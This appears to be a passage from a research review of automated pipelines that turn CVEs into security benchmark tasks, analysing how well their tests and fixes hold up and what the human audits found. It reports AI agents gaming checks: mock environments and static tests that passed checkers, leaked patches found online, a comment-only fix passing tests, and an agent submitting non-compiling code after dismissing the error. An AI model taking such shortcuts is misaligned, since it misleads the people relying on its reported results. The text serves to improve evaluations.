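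The flag is reliable only if the script prints it under the right condition. A script that always printed the flag would pass the Flag Checker, so the critic has to detect this fault by reading the script. Ullah and colleagues used o3 both to write the checks and to critique them, because no other model they tried as a critic detected subtle faults in the logic. Two agents running on the same model may well miss the same faults.

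**Paired tests.** Of the three forms, only CVE-Factory's pair of test files covers all four results. It also works for flaws that cause no crash. Its weakness, which mocks share, is that construction agents write both the tests and the reference fix.

An automatic check should test whether the harm occurred rather than rely on a message about it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* compares security tests in several earlier benchmarks. In one of them, SALLM, a test for a file-deletion flaw looks for an expected error message but does not check that the protected file still exists. A program could print the message and delete the file anyway. By contrast, a path traversal test in the benchmark CWEval creates real files, runs the program and examines what it returns.

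### Two checks for the sqlparse flaw

Two checks for the same PoC can differ greatly, as they did in the sqlparse run. Both checks run the script with 10,000 nested brackets and print the flag if they find a `RecursionError`.

| | First version | After the critic's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Version of sqlparse | Not checked | Must be below 0.5.0 |
| How the PoC runs | As a separate program, with a limit of 20 seconds | Inside the check's own Python process |
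| Evidence required | An error exit and the word "RecursionError" in the output | A real `RecursionError` whose error report mentions `sqlparse/sql.py` |

The first version is easy to fool. A PoC that printed "RecursionError" and exited with an error code would get the flag without using sqlparse. A valid PoC could also fail by exceeding the time limit on a slow machine.

The first version of the check could print the flag on repaired code. For example, a patch might catch the `RecursionError` and raise a milder error that the calling program can handle. Python's traceback for the new error normally includes the old one, so the check would still find the word it searches for.

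The improved version avoids this because it catches the exception instead of searching printed text for the error's name. It also requires the error report to include the file that contains the flaw, so a recursion error in the PoC's own code would not normally count.

The check still has weaknesses. It compares version numbers as text, so it would treat a future version 0.10.0 as older than 0.5.0. More seriously, the PoC now runs in the same process as the check, where the flag is an ordinary constant, so a hostile PoC could find the flag and print it. This matters little during construction, when the PoC already exists and the check cannot alter it, but it would matter if somebody used the script to score an agent that could write its own PoC.

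The version test also makes it harder to check the script on repaired code. On sqlparse 0.5.0, the script stops before the attack begins and prints no flag. That is the correct result, but it does not show whether the script can detect a repair. A better test would apply the patch to version 0.4.4 and leave the version number unchanged.

### Time and memory limits

Some denial-of-service flaws cause no distinctive error. The program becomes slow or uses too much memory, so the check needs a time or memory limit. CVE-Genie used limits of 3 seconds for CVE-2024-3651 and 300 MB of peak memory for CVE-2025-27144.

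An attack that takes 4 seconds on CVE-Genie's virtual machine, which has two virtual processors, would take 2 seconds on a machine twice as fast and fail the check, which requires more than 3 seconds. A busy machine can cause the opposite mistake by slowing a harmless input past that limit. Memory use can also vary, for example with how often a language's runtime frees unused memory. Ullah and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine attack could pass on one machine and fail on another.

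A comparison on the same machine would be more reliable than a fixed time limit. The check could time a harmless input of the same length, or double the length of the malicious input and measure how sharply the running time rises. It could also run the attack on the patched version, which should finish quickly. The sqlparse check depends less on the machine, because 10,000 levels of nesting far exceed Python's default limit of about 1,000 nested calls on any machine.

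### When the rule rejects a valid attack

The checks so far have used a PoC that the pipeline already has. The before-and-after rule is less reliable when a benchmark uses it to judge new PoCs from the agents being tested, as CyberGym does.

Lee and colleagues found cases in SEC-bench Pro where the before-and-after rule gives the wrong result. For the Linux flaw CVE-2023-31248, an agent's PoC caused the expected use-after-free error in the right source file. The newest kernel blocked the PoC, but the kernel with only the official patch still crashed because the PoC also reached a closely related bug that developers fixed later. The before-and-after rule would therefore have rejected a valid PoC.

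The rule can also accept a PoC for the wrong flaw. If the PoC triggers a different bug but the patched version happens to run cleanly, the results look the same as for a correct solution.

SEC-bench Pro therefore runs each PoC on three versions: vulnerable, fixed and latest. A language model then reads the results, the PoC and the details of the target flaw, and decides whether that flaw caused the crash. Lee and colleagues counted 464 successful attempts across the tested agents after checking the relevant verdicts by hand. The model accepted 455 attempts, 4 of them wrongly, and missed 13 successful ones. A strict rule comparing results before and after the fix missed 204.

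That last number probably overstates the problem for CyberGym. The strict rule in the comparison required the patched program to exit cleanly, so an attempt failed if the program exited with an ordinary JavaScript error, even though nothing had crashed. Lee and colleagues themselves describe CyberGym's rule as requiring only that the sanitizer report no crash after the patch.

Lee and colleagues tried adding the latest version to the rule, accepting any PoC that crashed the vulnerable version and ran cleanly on either the fixed or the latest one. This still produced 61 wrong successes because it did not check which bug had caused the crash. For new PoCs, a check needs evidence about the location and type of the error as well as a comparison between versions.

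The privileges a PoC runs with also matter. Many Linux flaws are serious because an ordinary user can exploit them, but an early SEC-bench Pro evaluation ran every PoC as root, the account with full control of the system. When Lee and colleagues reran GPT-5.5's 73 successful PoCs for flaws that ordinary users can reach, this time without root, 49 failed. Those 49 had caused the right crash but did not show the danger that the CVE describes. The final version runs each PoC with the privileges that the flaw requires.

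### LSCBench's control runs

LSCBench, which has agents write missing code from prompts that don't mention security, puts more effort into checking its tests. Its developers found that many of CVE-Factory's tests read the source code instead of running an attack, so they had experts and an agent write new ones.

The agent that writes the tests can try them on both versions of the software, but a script determines the final result in a fresh environment. Of 226 CVEs from CVE-Factory, 215 passed this before-and-after check. To prevent accidental passes, a test suite that cannot run must count as failed, not skipped, and the functional and security tests must reach the program in the same way, for example through the same web service. An agent that blocks attacks by shutting down the service then fails the functional tests.

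Three control runs follow:

| What the benchmark submits | Functional tests | Security tests | What the run can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Must pass | Must pass | A task that nobody could solve |
| Nothing, so the requested code is still missing | Must fail | Must fail | Tests that give credit for no work |
| The vulnerable code, with the fix pasted in as comments | Not the purpose of the run | Must fail | Tests that look for words from the fix |

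In the last run, each line that the official patch adds goes into the vulnerable code as a comment. The program behaves as before, but its source now contains the text of the fix, so any security test that passes must be matching text rather than checking behavior. In one original CVE-Factory task, a single comment satisfied tests that searched a served web page.

In the final round, the reference solution passed all 762 tasks, and the empty submission, which leaves the required code missing, failed as required in 754. In most of the other eight, the service could not start without the missing file, so the attack had no running service to target and the security tests passed. LSCBench's developers removed all seven groups of tasks that contained these eight.

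These controls cannot catch every test that depends on source code. A test might ignore comments but still require the program to call one particular function. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* notes such a test in another benchmark, SUSVIBES. If a patch only deletes code, there are no added lines to paste in as comments, so the comment control is the same as an ordinary run on the vulnerable code.

A reference solution also doesn't show that the tests accept other correct solutions. Checking that requires at least one correct solution written differently. The evaluation happened to produce some. In a task from libheif, an image library, the original code failed to handle an empty list. Two models' fixes stopped when the list was empty, another model's fix returned zero, and a fourth's also limited the number of steps. All four passed. This is encouraging for that task, but benchmark builders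 could deliberately include such alternatives before scoring begins.

LSCBench also protects its tests from the agent being tested. When the agent finishes, the benchmark copies only the files the agent was allowed to edit into a new container, rebuilds the project there and runs the hidden tests. Changes the agent made elsewhere, such as to a build script, do not affect the score.

### Removing the answer

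Even with a perfect success check, a task measures very little if the tested agent can find the answer instead of working it out. Benchmark builders remove several kinds of clue, but they cannot remove what a model memorized in training.

In GitHub discussions, developers often post a possible patch below the bug report. Two SEC-bench authors read all the reports and removed these patches, but kept the rest of the discussion because real engineers use it to work out what went wrong. The remaining text can still describe the fix. Removing every useful comment would be safer, but it would make the reports less realistic. The SEC-bench paper calls the benchmark "fully automated", although this step was manual.

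A project's Git history stores its earlier versions and the changes between them. If it includes commits made after the vulnerable version, an agent can look up the official patch with a single command. LSCBench deletes the entire history, because even older commits contain the code that its agents have to write. Agents then lose an ordinary tool, since developers often use the history to find out why a line of code exists. For repair tasks, deleting only the later commits would preserve most of the history's value.

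**Compiled copies.** Deleting a source file may leave a compiled version elsewhere in the container, which an agent could run or convert back into readable code. LSCBench removes the project's compiled programs, installed Python modules and any download caches that might hold the original package. It keeps libraries from other projects because the software needs them.

Deleting a file during a build may not remove it from the container image, because Docker stores the results of successive build steps in layers. The Creta task copies the plugin's zip file into the image and deletes it in a later step, but the file remains in the earlier layer. This is harmless because the zip contains only the vulnerable version. If it contained the fix, anyone with the image could recover the fix. LSCBench merges all the layers into one before release.

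Removing the files can break the build, so LSCBench does this before testing the vulnerable and fixed versions. That way, any damage shows up while the benchmark is being constructed and does not count against a tested agent.

Agents can also find answers online. In early SEC-bench Pro runs, Codex had internet access and found the exact patches for two Linux flaws and the original PoC for another. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks with internet access and 106 in the final offline runs. Lee and colleagues also changed the privileges and the scoring between these runs, so the difference can't be attributed to internet access alone.

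Working offline can also make it harder for agents to compile their code. In one LSCBench task, the Java build tool Maven failed because it could not download the files it needed. Some agents found copies of the libraries on the machine and compiled their code another way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dismissed the failure as a network problem and submitted code that did not compile. Giving up was a mistake, but a developer with a normal connection would probably have seen the compiler's error at once. A local package server with only approved files could avoid this problem without giving agents access to the answers.

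The SEC-bench Pro paper points out that SEC-bench's sanitizer reports and CyberGym's descriptions can name the vulnerable function, which removes much of the search for the bug. The Creta task's instructions do the same.

SEC-bench Pro leaves out the crash report but names the source files or folders to examine, so agents do not have to search the whole browser engine or kernel. A crash report counts as a leak when the task is to find an unknown flaw, because someone doing that work would not have one. Engineers reproducing or repairing a reported crash normally have the report, so removing it makes those tasks less realistic.

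Repair tasks need a similar compromise. An agent told only that something is wrong with the plugin might fix a different flaw and fail a test for the intended one. Describing what the user did and saw would identify the problem without naming the function.

LSCBench has to describe the missing code in detail without revealing how to make it safe. One agent writes the specification without seeing the fix. A second agent, which is given the fix, removes any sentence that reveals it or requires the vulnerable behavior, and an expert then reviews the result. When the task covers only part of a file, LSCBench removes whole functions where it can, because removing only the changed lines would show where the repair belongs.

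Even a neutral specification can contain a hint. The one for the libheif task mentions images that lack certain references, without specifying the result for them. The security tests use exactly these malformed images. Five of the six models handled them safely. A writer who had seen neither the tests nor the fix might not have mentioned that case.

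## Human audits and comparisons with expert-built tasks

Mocks and static tests can pass every automatic check, so three research teams also had people inspect their finished tasks. LSCBench, a separate benchmark that reuses CVE-Factory's tasks, provides an outside assessment of them.

| Pipeline | What people inspected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | Random samples of 50 reported successes and 50 reported failures | All 50 successes correct, 12 failures wrongly rejected |
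| CVE-Factory | All 499 reported successes | 187 rejected |
| SEC-bench | All 200 finished instances | 17 needed repair, though a script found these |
| CVE-Factory, by LSCBench's experts | Tests of CVE-Factory tasks | Unfit for grading, so LSCBench replaced them |

### CVE-Genie: 100 sampled runs

After running CVE-Genie on 841 CVEs, Ullah and colleagues drew their two samples at random and reviewed each stage by hand. They judged the installation and the exploit by the criteria from their earlier trials of different models. The success check had to run the exploit unchanged and use precise, reliable logic.

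All 50 sampled successes met these criteria. A few of the 428 reported successes could still be false, because a sample of 50 can easily miss a rare problem. If a share *p* of the successes were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 5.8 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the false share is therefore about 6 percent, or roughly 25 of the 428.

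The calculation assumes that the reviewers noticed every error. Ullah and colleagues based both the critics' instructions and their own criteria on the same list of mistakes, so the critics and the reviewers could both miss a kind of mistake that was not on the list. The criteria also do not include running the success check on patched software, so a reviewer would have to read the script to spot a check that prints the flag on repaired code.

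Of the 50 reported failures, 12 had a correct exploit, which CVE-Genie had rejected because the agents' logs did not contain enough proof or detail. That is 24 percent (95 percent interval about 13 to 38 percent), so roughly 100 of all 413 failures may have had a working exploit. Many of these would still need a success check before they could become tasks, because CVE-Genie writes the check only after the exploit critic approves the exploit.

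The choice of critics partly explains the wrongly rejected exploits. When Ullah and colleagues compared the critics' verdicts with their own, the chosen critics were better at rejecting faulty work than at accepting valid work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they did not choose, accepted nearly every exploit. Strict critics make sense for a benchmark because a lost CVE only wastes money, while a false reproduction distorts every later score. But they may also make the benchmark less varied if they more often reject exploits for vulnerabilities that leave little evidence in a log.

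### CVE-Factory: every reported success

Luo and colleagues had people review all 499 tasks that CVE-Factory reported as successful. To pass, a task had to contain the vulnerable version from an official source, test it by carrying out a real attack, and have a reference fix that repairs the vulnerable code. Reviewers accepted 312 tasks and rejected 187.

| Reason for rejection | Tasks | Share of the 499 |
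|---|---|---|
| Mock of software that was inaccessible | 42 | 8.4% |
| Mock of software that was available | 52 | 10.4% |
| Static test, which reads the source code without attacking the program | 51 | 10.2% |
| The fix was already present somewhere in the environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Invalid reference fix | 8 | 1.6% |
| Test bypasses the web page and calls the code behind it | 5 | 1.0% |
| Other invalid test | 5 | 1.0% |
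| **Total** | **187** | **37.5%** |

Mocks, static tests and leaked fixes account for 169 of the 187 rejections (90 percent), and the Checker should have removed all of these. It may have removed many other cases, but its approval is clearly not enough to show that a task is free of these problems.

Luo and colleagues exclude the 42 mocks of inaccessible software from their success rate because no automated system could have obtained the real programs. That is reasonable for measuring how well the agents build tasks. But the 42 should count as errors when judging whether a reported success can be trusted, because CVE-Factory's Analyzer could have ended those attempts by reporting that the software was unavailable. Even with the mocks excluded, reviewers rejected 145 of 457 tasks, or 32 percent.

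For SQL injection, Luo and colleagues report a higher rate of false successes, 37.9 percent. They attribute this to agents that bypassed the web page and called the code behind it. However, reviewers rejected only five tasks of any type for this reason. Unless the reviewers listed similar cases under other headings, most of the false SQL injection tasks must have had a different problem. The rate is also not much higher than the overall rate of 34 percent (187 tasks rejected out of 554 CVEs attempted).

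### Why the two audits differ so much

The gap between CVE-Genie's zero errors in 50 and CVE-Factory's 187 in 499 is partly due to differences in what the pipelines produce. CVE-Genie does not supply a reference fix, so it cannot leak one or supply a bad one. It accepts only CVEs with public source code, and its success checks must run an exploit, so they cannot be purely static.

Excluding all the rejections that these differences could explain leaves 62 rejections among 457 CVE-Factory tasks, about 14 percent. If CVE-Genie had the same error rate, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 50 would be less than one in a thousand. The remaining difference could come from CVE-Genie's strict critics, which helped limit its reported successes to 51 percent of CVEs, compared with 90 percent for CVE-Factory. The reviewers may also have applied different standards. For example, CVE-Genie's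 criteria do not explicitly require an attack on a web application to go through its web page.

### SEC-bench: three rounds of patch inspection

Two SEC-bench authors, each with more than five years of security engineering experience, inspected all the finished instances. They removed patches from the bug reports and checked the reference patches in three rounds. In the first, they read each patch and compared it with the official one to make sure it did not simply delete the vulnerable code. The second was the scripted rerun that found 17 problem cases, which they repaired by hand in the third.

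The 17 cases (which would be 8.5 percent of the 200 instances) do not measure how many errors the human reviewers found. Lee and colleagues give no count for the first round, the only one in which a person judged whether a patch was sound. The reviewers inspected bug reports and patches, while the evidence for the PoCs comes from the sanitizer.

Comparing patches with the official ones also has a limit, because an official fix can introduce a new vulnerability. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an example from ImageMagick.

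### Exchanging parts with PatchEval

Luo and colleagues also compared CVE-Factory's tasks with expert-built ones from PatchEval, the collection of 230 flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go that Liu and colleagues used to test Cve2PoC. Security experts had reproduced these flaws by hand. Luo and colleagues left out 15 that did not work on their hardware and had CVE-Factory rebuild the other 215 from the same initial information.

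Each flaw then had two versions of its environment, tests and fix, one from the experts and one from CVE-Factory. Luo and colleagues combined parts from both to see whether they worked together.

| Part of CVE-Factory's task being checked | Environment | Tests | Fix | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Experts | Experts | CVE-Factory | 95.35% |
| Tests | Experts | CVE-Factory | None, according to the paper | 54.88% |
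| Environment | CVE-Factory | CVE-Factory | Experts | 96.13%, after exclusions |

An agent also compared the two sets of tests and rated 73.91 percent of CVE-Factory's as equal to the experts' or better. Luo and colleagues conclude that CVE-Factory "matches or exceeds expert-level reproductions" in all three respects. The evidence is good for the fixes, fairly good for the environments and weak for the tests.

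**Fixes.** The 95.35 percent is 205 of 215 fixes. This is the most convincing result, because experts wrote both the environment and the tests. Luo and colleagues attribute the few failures to a difference in style, since CVE-Factory tends to edit single lines while the experts' patches replace whole blocks. For CVE-2023-33967, the expert patch blocks SQL injection only in MySQL syntax, while CVE-Factory's also covers PostgreSQL.

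The result does not show that CVE-Factory can devise fixes as well as an expert. Some of the flaws date from 2021 and 2023, and its agents could search the web for the official patches or may have seen them in training. Reusing a public patch is acceptable when building a task, but it is easier than writing a fix.

CVE-Factory's tests passed in 118 of the 215 expert environments (54.88 percent). Luo and colleagues expected more to pass and investigated the failures. They attribute 16.03 percentage points to stricter security requirements and 29.09 to tests that need the complete running system, where the experts had tested a single part. These two causes account for every failure, so they attribute none to faulty tests.

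That is hard to believe, because reviewers in the audit described above found static or otherwise invalid tests in 56 of 499 tasks. An expert's fix would fail a static test that looks for the wording of CVE-Factory's own fix, and that failure could easily be mistaken for evidence of a stricter requirement.

The explanation also doesn't fit the experiment as described. Luo and colleagues say they ran the tests on "unpatched" environments, where a security test should fail because the flaw is still there. A stricter test should detect the flaw at least as often, so strictness cannot explain a wrong result. The explanation makes sense only if the experts' fixes were in place, as in the example Luo and colleagues give.

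That example is CVE-2021-21384, a flaw in shescape, a JavaScript library that makes text safe to use in system commands. An attacker could bypass its protection with null characters, invisible characters with the code zero. The expert fix removes them in the library's Unix code but not in its Windows code. CVE-Factory's test file checks both, and with the expert fix, three of its 24 tests failed, all of them Windows tests. CVE-Factory's own fix changes both files, and Luo and colleagues report that it passed all 24 tests. However, the published log of that run lists one Windows test as failed but gives a total of zero failures.

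Luo and colleagues treat this as proof that the experts left Windows users vulnerable. The experts may well have missed something, but the published Windows tests do not demonstrate an attack. They call the library's Windows function directly and check that no null character remains in the result, without passing that result to a Windows command line to see whether an attack works. They also test a single function, which is the approach that Luo and colleagues criticise in PatchEval.

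**Environments.** The experts' fixes passed CVE-Factory's tests in 96.13 percent of its environments, after Luo and colleagues excluded cases where the tests were "demonstrably stricter". That percentage matches 174 of 181 tasks, which would mean they excluded 34 of 215, close to the 16 percent they had attributed to stricter security requirements. On those figures, counting the excluded tasks as failures would lower the rate to 81 percent.

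This is still useful evidence against mocks, because a patch for the real program usually won't apply to a small stand-in that lacks the files it changes. But PatchEval contains only flaws from GitHub repositories in three languages, and each of its tasks runs in a single container. On the more varied set of 554 CVEs, mocks were the most common reason for rejection.

Luo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to CVE-Factory tests that check for the behavior of only one fix when a flaw has several valid ones. They count this as a mismatch between fix and test, and say that some of PatchEval's tests have the same problem. In a benchmark this is a defect, because an agent could repair the flaw correctly and still fail.

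The agent rated a test as better if it covered everything in the expert version plus other attacks, and automatically rated static tests as worse. By these ratings, about 26 percent of CVE-Factory's tests were worse than the experts', which hardly supports a claim to match experts on tests. The criteria also favour broader tests, so the extra Windows tests in the shescape case would count in CVE-Factory's favour whether or not they correspond to a real attack. It would be more convincing to have security experts rate a sample without knowing who wrote each test.

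### LSCBench: five experts reject the tests

LSCBench was intended to use CVE-Factory's tasks to score agents that write new code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* reports that the five security experts employed for this work, each with at least three years of industry experience, judged the original tests unfit for grading. Some tests searched the patched file for a keyword or the text of an error message. Others only checked that a package's name appeared in a list of modules, or never loaded the project.

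The paper says that "many" security tests had such problems but does not count them, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The main text says that experts rewrote the tests with the help of an agent, while the appendix says that an agent running Qwen3.8-Max wrote them and experts then reviewed and amended them. In either case, LSCBench still used an agent to help produce the replacement tests, but gave it stricter instructions, checked the results by script and had an expert review every set of tests.

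LSCBench contains 150 vulnerability scenarios selected from an initial 326. The experts built 100 of the initial scenarios from flaws in Java applications at their companies. The other 226 came from a pool of 1,177 CVE-Factory tasks.

| Scenarios remaining after each step | From CVE-Factory | Expert-built Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial selection | 226 | 100 | 326 |
| New tests give the right results before and after the fix | 215 | 100 | 315 |
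| Coding tasks of all three sizes work and pass their controls | 174 | 93 | 267 |
| Review of the written specifications | 166 | 88 | 254 |
| Final control runs | 164 | 83 | 247 |
| Final selection | 115 | 35 | 150 |

More than half of the drop from 326 scenarios to 150 came from selection rather than quality problems. The checks removed 79 scenarios. The experts left out another 97 that had passed every check, to balance the languages and cover the most important weakness types.

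Checks removed the most scenarios when LSCBench turned each one into coding tasks of three sizes, a use CVE-Factory did not design its packages for. This step removed 19 percent of the CVE-Factory scenarios and 7 percent of the Java ones. Agent-built environments may be somewhat more fragile, but the comparison is rough because the Java scenarios were all in one language and made specifically for LSCBench.

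One expert reviewed each scenario's specification, which took 20 to 45 minutes. The reviewers used written rules to check for four defects: a requirement that forces the vulnerable design, a hint that reveals the fix, a missing or unreachable interface, and text copied from the tests. A second expert independently reviewed 30 tasks and reached the same verdict on more than 93 percent of them, which probably means 28 of 30. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds if most tasks were fine, because two reviewers who each accepted 95 percent of tasks at random would agree about 90 percent of the time.

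### How both findings can hold

The results from PatchEval and LSCBench mostly concern different parts of a task, so they conflict less than they seem to. PatchEval's experts provide good evidence that CVE-Factory's fixes are sound, and some evidence that its environments are. LSCBench's experts criticised the tests, which were also the weakest part in Luo and colleagues' own results.

LSCBench even supports the favourable findings. With new tests, 215 of the 226 CVE-Factory scenarios (95 percent) gave the right results before and after the reference fix. This would hardly be possible if the environments did not run or the fixes did not work. The result is weaker evidence about mocks, which can pass the same check. LSCBench probably avoided most mocks, however, because it favoured large repositories and mocks are usually small.

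The two comparisons also used different standards. In the shescape case, PatchEval's test calls one function and compares the result with the expected text. A CVE-Factory test can be as good as PatchEval's and still not meet LSCBench's standard, which requires a real attack through the program's normal interface. The higher standard is especially important for LSCBench because its agents may have to write a whole file or a large part of a repository. A test that depends on one internal function can work reasonably well for a small repair, but it will reject a sound program that is organised differently. A security test that an agent can pass by adding a comment is inadequate for either purpose.

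LSCBench probably also drew on unreviewed tasks. Luo and colleagues' reviewers accepted only 312 tasks, so at least 865 of the 1,177 in LSCBench's pool must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the tasks generated for training. LSCBench then chose the largest and most complicated ones. CVE-Factory's agents were most likely to take shortcuts on such tasks, judging by the examples where they gave a program's complexity as the reason. Static tests may therefore have been more common in LSCBench's selection than in CVE-Factory's output as a whole, and should be rarer in LiveCVEBench, which uses only reviewed tasks.

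Anyone who reuses CVE-Factory's unreviewed tasks can therefore expect to keep most of the environments and fixes but to check or replace the tests. Running LSCBench's control, in which the fix is pasted in as comments, would be an easy first step because it needs no expert and exposes some of the worst static tests.

### Can a model replace the reviewers?

Reviewing every task by hand limits how many tasks a pipeline can produce. LSCBench's specification reviews took 20 to 45 minutes per task, and at that pace one expert would need about 330 to 750 hours to review 1,000 tasks. A model would be faster, but the audits give mixed evidence on whether it could replace the expert.

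With no disagreements in 500 cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 0.6 percent. This would be an excellent result if the cases were new to the people who wrote the instructions, but Luo and colleagues do not say that they were. The number is close to the 499 successes that people had already reviewed, so the model may have audited the same tasks whose faults had shaped its instructions. In that case, the agreement shows that the instructions describe the known faults well, but not that the model would catch faults in new tasks.

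LSCBench still used human reviewers after an agent had corrected the specifications. It does not report how many defects only the experts caught, so it is unclear how much the human review added.

A fair test of a model auditor would finalize the auditor's instructions first and then use newly built tasks from other projects. People would have to judge these tasks before seeing the model's verdicts. The results should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected tasks separately, because when most tasks are good, the overall agreement rate can be high even if the auditor accepts many mocks.

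## How many CVEs become valid tasks, and at what cost

CVE-Factory's success rate is 90, 66 or 56 percent, depending on which CVEs go into the denominator and whether people have checked the results. The other pipelines' yields also depend on the denominator. For example, SEC-bench's 200 tasks are 22 percent of the CVEs its agents attempted, but 0.5 percent of the records its scripts collected.

### Yields on the same denominator

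The number of CVEs that agents attempted is the most useful denominator because it excludes those a selection rule had already removed. In the tables below, a dagger (†) marks figures calculated from published numbers.

| Pipeline | Attempted | Reported as successful | Result of human checks | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 898 | 200 | 200 valid, including 17 repaired | 22% |
| CVE-Genie | 841 | 428 | No errors in a sample of 50 | 51% |
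| CVE-Factory | 554 | 499 | 312 valid | 56%† |
| SEC-bench Pro, V8 only | 450 reports at the start | 103 | No separate count | 23%† |

For SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues collected 38,201 records from 7,926 projects. They found enough documentation for 4,836 of these and a sanitizer report for 898. These two steps removed 98 percent of the records†, but they depended on what people had published about each flaw, so they don't show how well the agents work.

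SEC-bench Pro has 344 tasks: 103 from V8, 104 from SpiderMonkey and 137 from the Linux kernel. Lee and colleagues give a starting count only for V8, so the yields for the other two cannot be calculated. V8's yield of 23 percent probably reflects both reports that lacked a PoC or a fix and reports that the agents could not rebuild, so it is not a success rate for the agents alone.

SEC-bench also has to produce a reference fix, which CVE-Genie does not, and it loses some CVEs at that step. If SEC-bench had stopped at a working PoC, its yield would have been 32 percent†, which is the better figure to compare with CVE-Genie's 51 percent. Much of the remaining gap could come from the choice of CVEs, since SEC-bench attempts only memory errors in C and C++. CVE-Genie also had up to three runs at each CVE.

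SEC-bench and CVE-Factory also handled faulty tasks differently. SEC-bench repaired 17 and kept them. Without them, its yield would have been 20 percent†. CVE-Factory's reviewers instead rejected 187 faulty tasks. Of these, 94 were mocks, which would need a new environment. The other 93 had problems that might be repairable, such as a static test or a leaked fix. If all 93 repairs worked, CVE-Factory's yield would rise from 56 to 73 percent†.

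CVE-Genie's 51 percent excludes CVEs that it wrongly rejected. The human audit suggests there are roughly 100 of these, and adding them would raise the total to 63 percent†, with a plausible range of 57 to 70 percent†. These percentages count CVEs with a working exploit, and not all of the added CVEs would become valid tasks.

### Where CVE-Factory's 66.2 percent comes from

Luo and colleagues give 66.2 percent as CVE-Factory's verified success rate, after "excluding objectively irreproducible cases". They do not state the denominator, but 312 valid tasks out of 471 gives exactly this percentage. The number 471 is what remains of the 554 after three exclusions:

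| Excluded CVEs | Number |
|---|---|
| Mocks of software that was inaccessible | 42 |
| Failures caused by the scripts that read test results | 35 |
| External problems, such as network timeouts | 6 |
| **Total** | **83**† |

Only the first group fits the description "objectively irreproducible". The 35 script failures came from a fault in CVE-Factory, and the six external failures might have succeeded on another day. Excluding only the inaccessible software gives 312 of 512, or 61 percent†. The most useful figure for estimating how many tasks a list of selected CVEs will yield is 56 percent, because that list will also contain some software that nobody can obtain.

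Luo and colleagues also give two totals for the CVEs they attempted, 454 in the introduction and 554 in the methods section. The larger number is almost certainly right, because it equals the sum of the 499 reported successes and 55 failures, and no whole number of successes out of 454 rounds to 66.2 percent.

Success rates by programming language probably use the wider denominator, because even the highest is slightly below the headline average of 66.2 percent. They range from 46.1 percent for shell scripts to 65.3 percent for JavaScript. Comparing a single language's rate with the headline figure would therefore make that language look harder than it is.

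Some valid tasks are also left out of benchmarks. The current release of LiveCVEBench has 190 tasks, or 34 percent of the 554 CVEs†.

### Where CVEs are lost

SEC-bench has the clearest record of where CVEs are lost, because each of its agents starts only if the previous one has succeeded. The published success rates for the three stages are 81.7, 39.4 and 69.2 percent. Their product is 22.3 percent, which matches the overall yield of 200 out of 898.

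| Stage | CVEs that reached it | CVEs that passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the software | 898 | 734† | 81.7% |
| Producing a working PoC | 734† | 289† | 39.4% |
| Preparing the patch | 289† | 200 | 69.2% |

The PoC stage accounts for 445 of the 698 losses, or 64 percent†. If every build succeeded, the overall yield would rise only to 27 percent, while a perfect PoC stage would raise it to 57 percent†. Both calculations assume that the additional CVEs would pass the later stages at the same rate as the others, which is optimistic if they are harder.

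Lee and colleagues attribute the low PoC rate to bug reports whose PoC is missing, wrong or out of date. For the compression tool UPX, for example, the builder succeeded for 96 percent of the 25 candidates, but the exploiter succeeded for only 16.7 percent of those that reached it. Many UPX reports lack detailed steps, and the flaws depend on how the tool compresses programs. The share of candidates that became tasks was even lower for the PHP interpreter, at 2 of 48, but was 21 of 34 for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language.

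These differences make the finished benchmark less varied than the list of candidates. GPAC and ImageMagick supplied 29 percent of the candidates but 37 percent of the tasks†. Another 183 candidates came from projects that produced no tasks†.

In CVE-Genie's early trials on 60 CVEs, more failed at setup, the first stage, than at any later stage. The best setup agent installed 32 programs correctly. Of those, 16 got a valid exploit, and 15 of the 16 also got a valid success check, which is 25 percent of the original 60†. SEC-bench has a higher build success rate, probably because it prepares much of the setup in advance.

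For the main run on 841 CVEs, Ullah and colleagues limited each CVE to $5 and 45 minutes. They based these limits on earlier tests, in which successes averaged about $2 and 18 minutes, and failures used up to $4 and 35 minutes. The $5 limit would have stopped the most expensive success in those tests, which cost $6.

Of the 413 failures in the main run, 198 reached one of the limits in all three attempts. The counts below come from approximate percentages in the paper.

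| Reason for failure | CVEs |
|---|---|
| Spending limit, while writing the exploit | About 93† |
| Spending limit, while building the software | About 65† |
| Time limit | About 40† |
| Operating system not supported | 7 |
| Other reasons, including wrongly rejected exploits | About 208† |

Higher limits would probably allow some of the 198 to succeed, but nobody knows how many. An agent that has spent $5 may be close to success or may have been searching the wrong part of the program from the start. Missing information can also cause failures that the table counts as budget failures. When Ullah and colleagues withheld patches in a separate test, agents often used up their budget looking for the vulnerable code.

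Most of the builds that reached the spending limit were of web applications, whose online installation guides the agents could not open. The time limit mainly affected compiled programs, which build so slowly that an agent has time for only three or four builds, even if it does nothing else. Giving compiled programs more time and web applications more money would be easy to test.

CVE-Genie also had a higher success rate on libraries than on mobile software (29 percent), desktop applications (18 percent) and blockchain software (8 percent). The last three groups are small, so their exact rates are not very reliable.

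**Losses at review.** Of CVE-Factory's 554 CVEs, 499 were reported as successes. Human reviewers then rejected 187 of these, which make up 77 percent of all the CVEs lost†. Only 14 CVEs failed because agents had used up their three retries.

The pipeline should have rejected some of these CVEs much earlier. Luo and colleagues list none that the Analyzer stopped for lack of source code, and the 42 with inaccessible software went through the whole pipeline and reached the reviewers as mocks. Stopping them at the start would not have produced more valid tasks, but it would have saved the cost of running five more agents and a human review for each one.

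### What repeated runs recover

When Ullah and colleagues reran CVE-Genie on its failures from the set of 60 CVEs, the total numbers of installed programs, exploits and success checks rose together and levelled off by the seventh run. If a program first installs on the fourth run, for example, the exploit agent can only then make its first attempt at that CVE.

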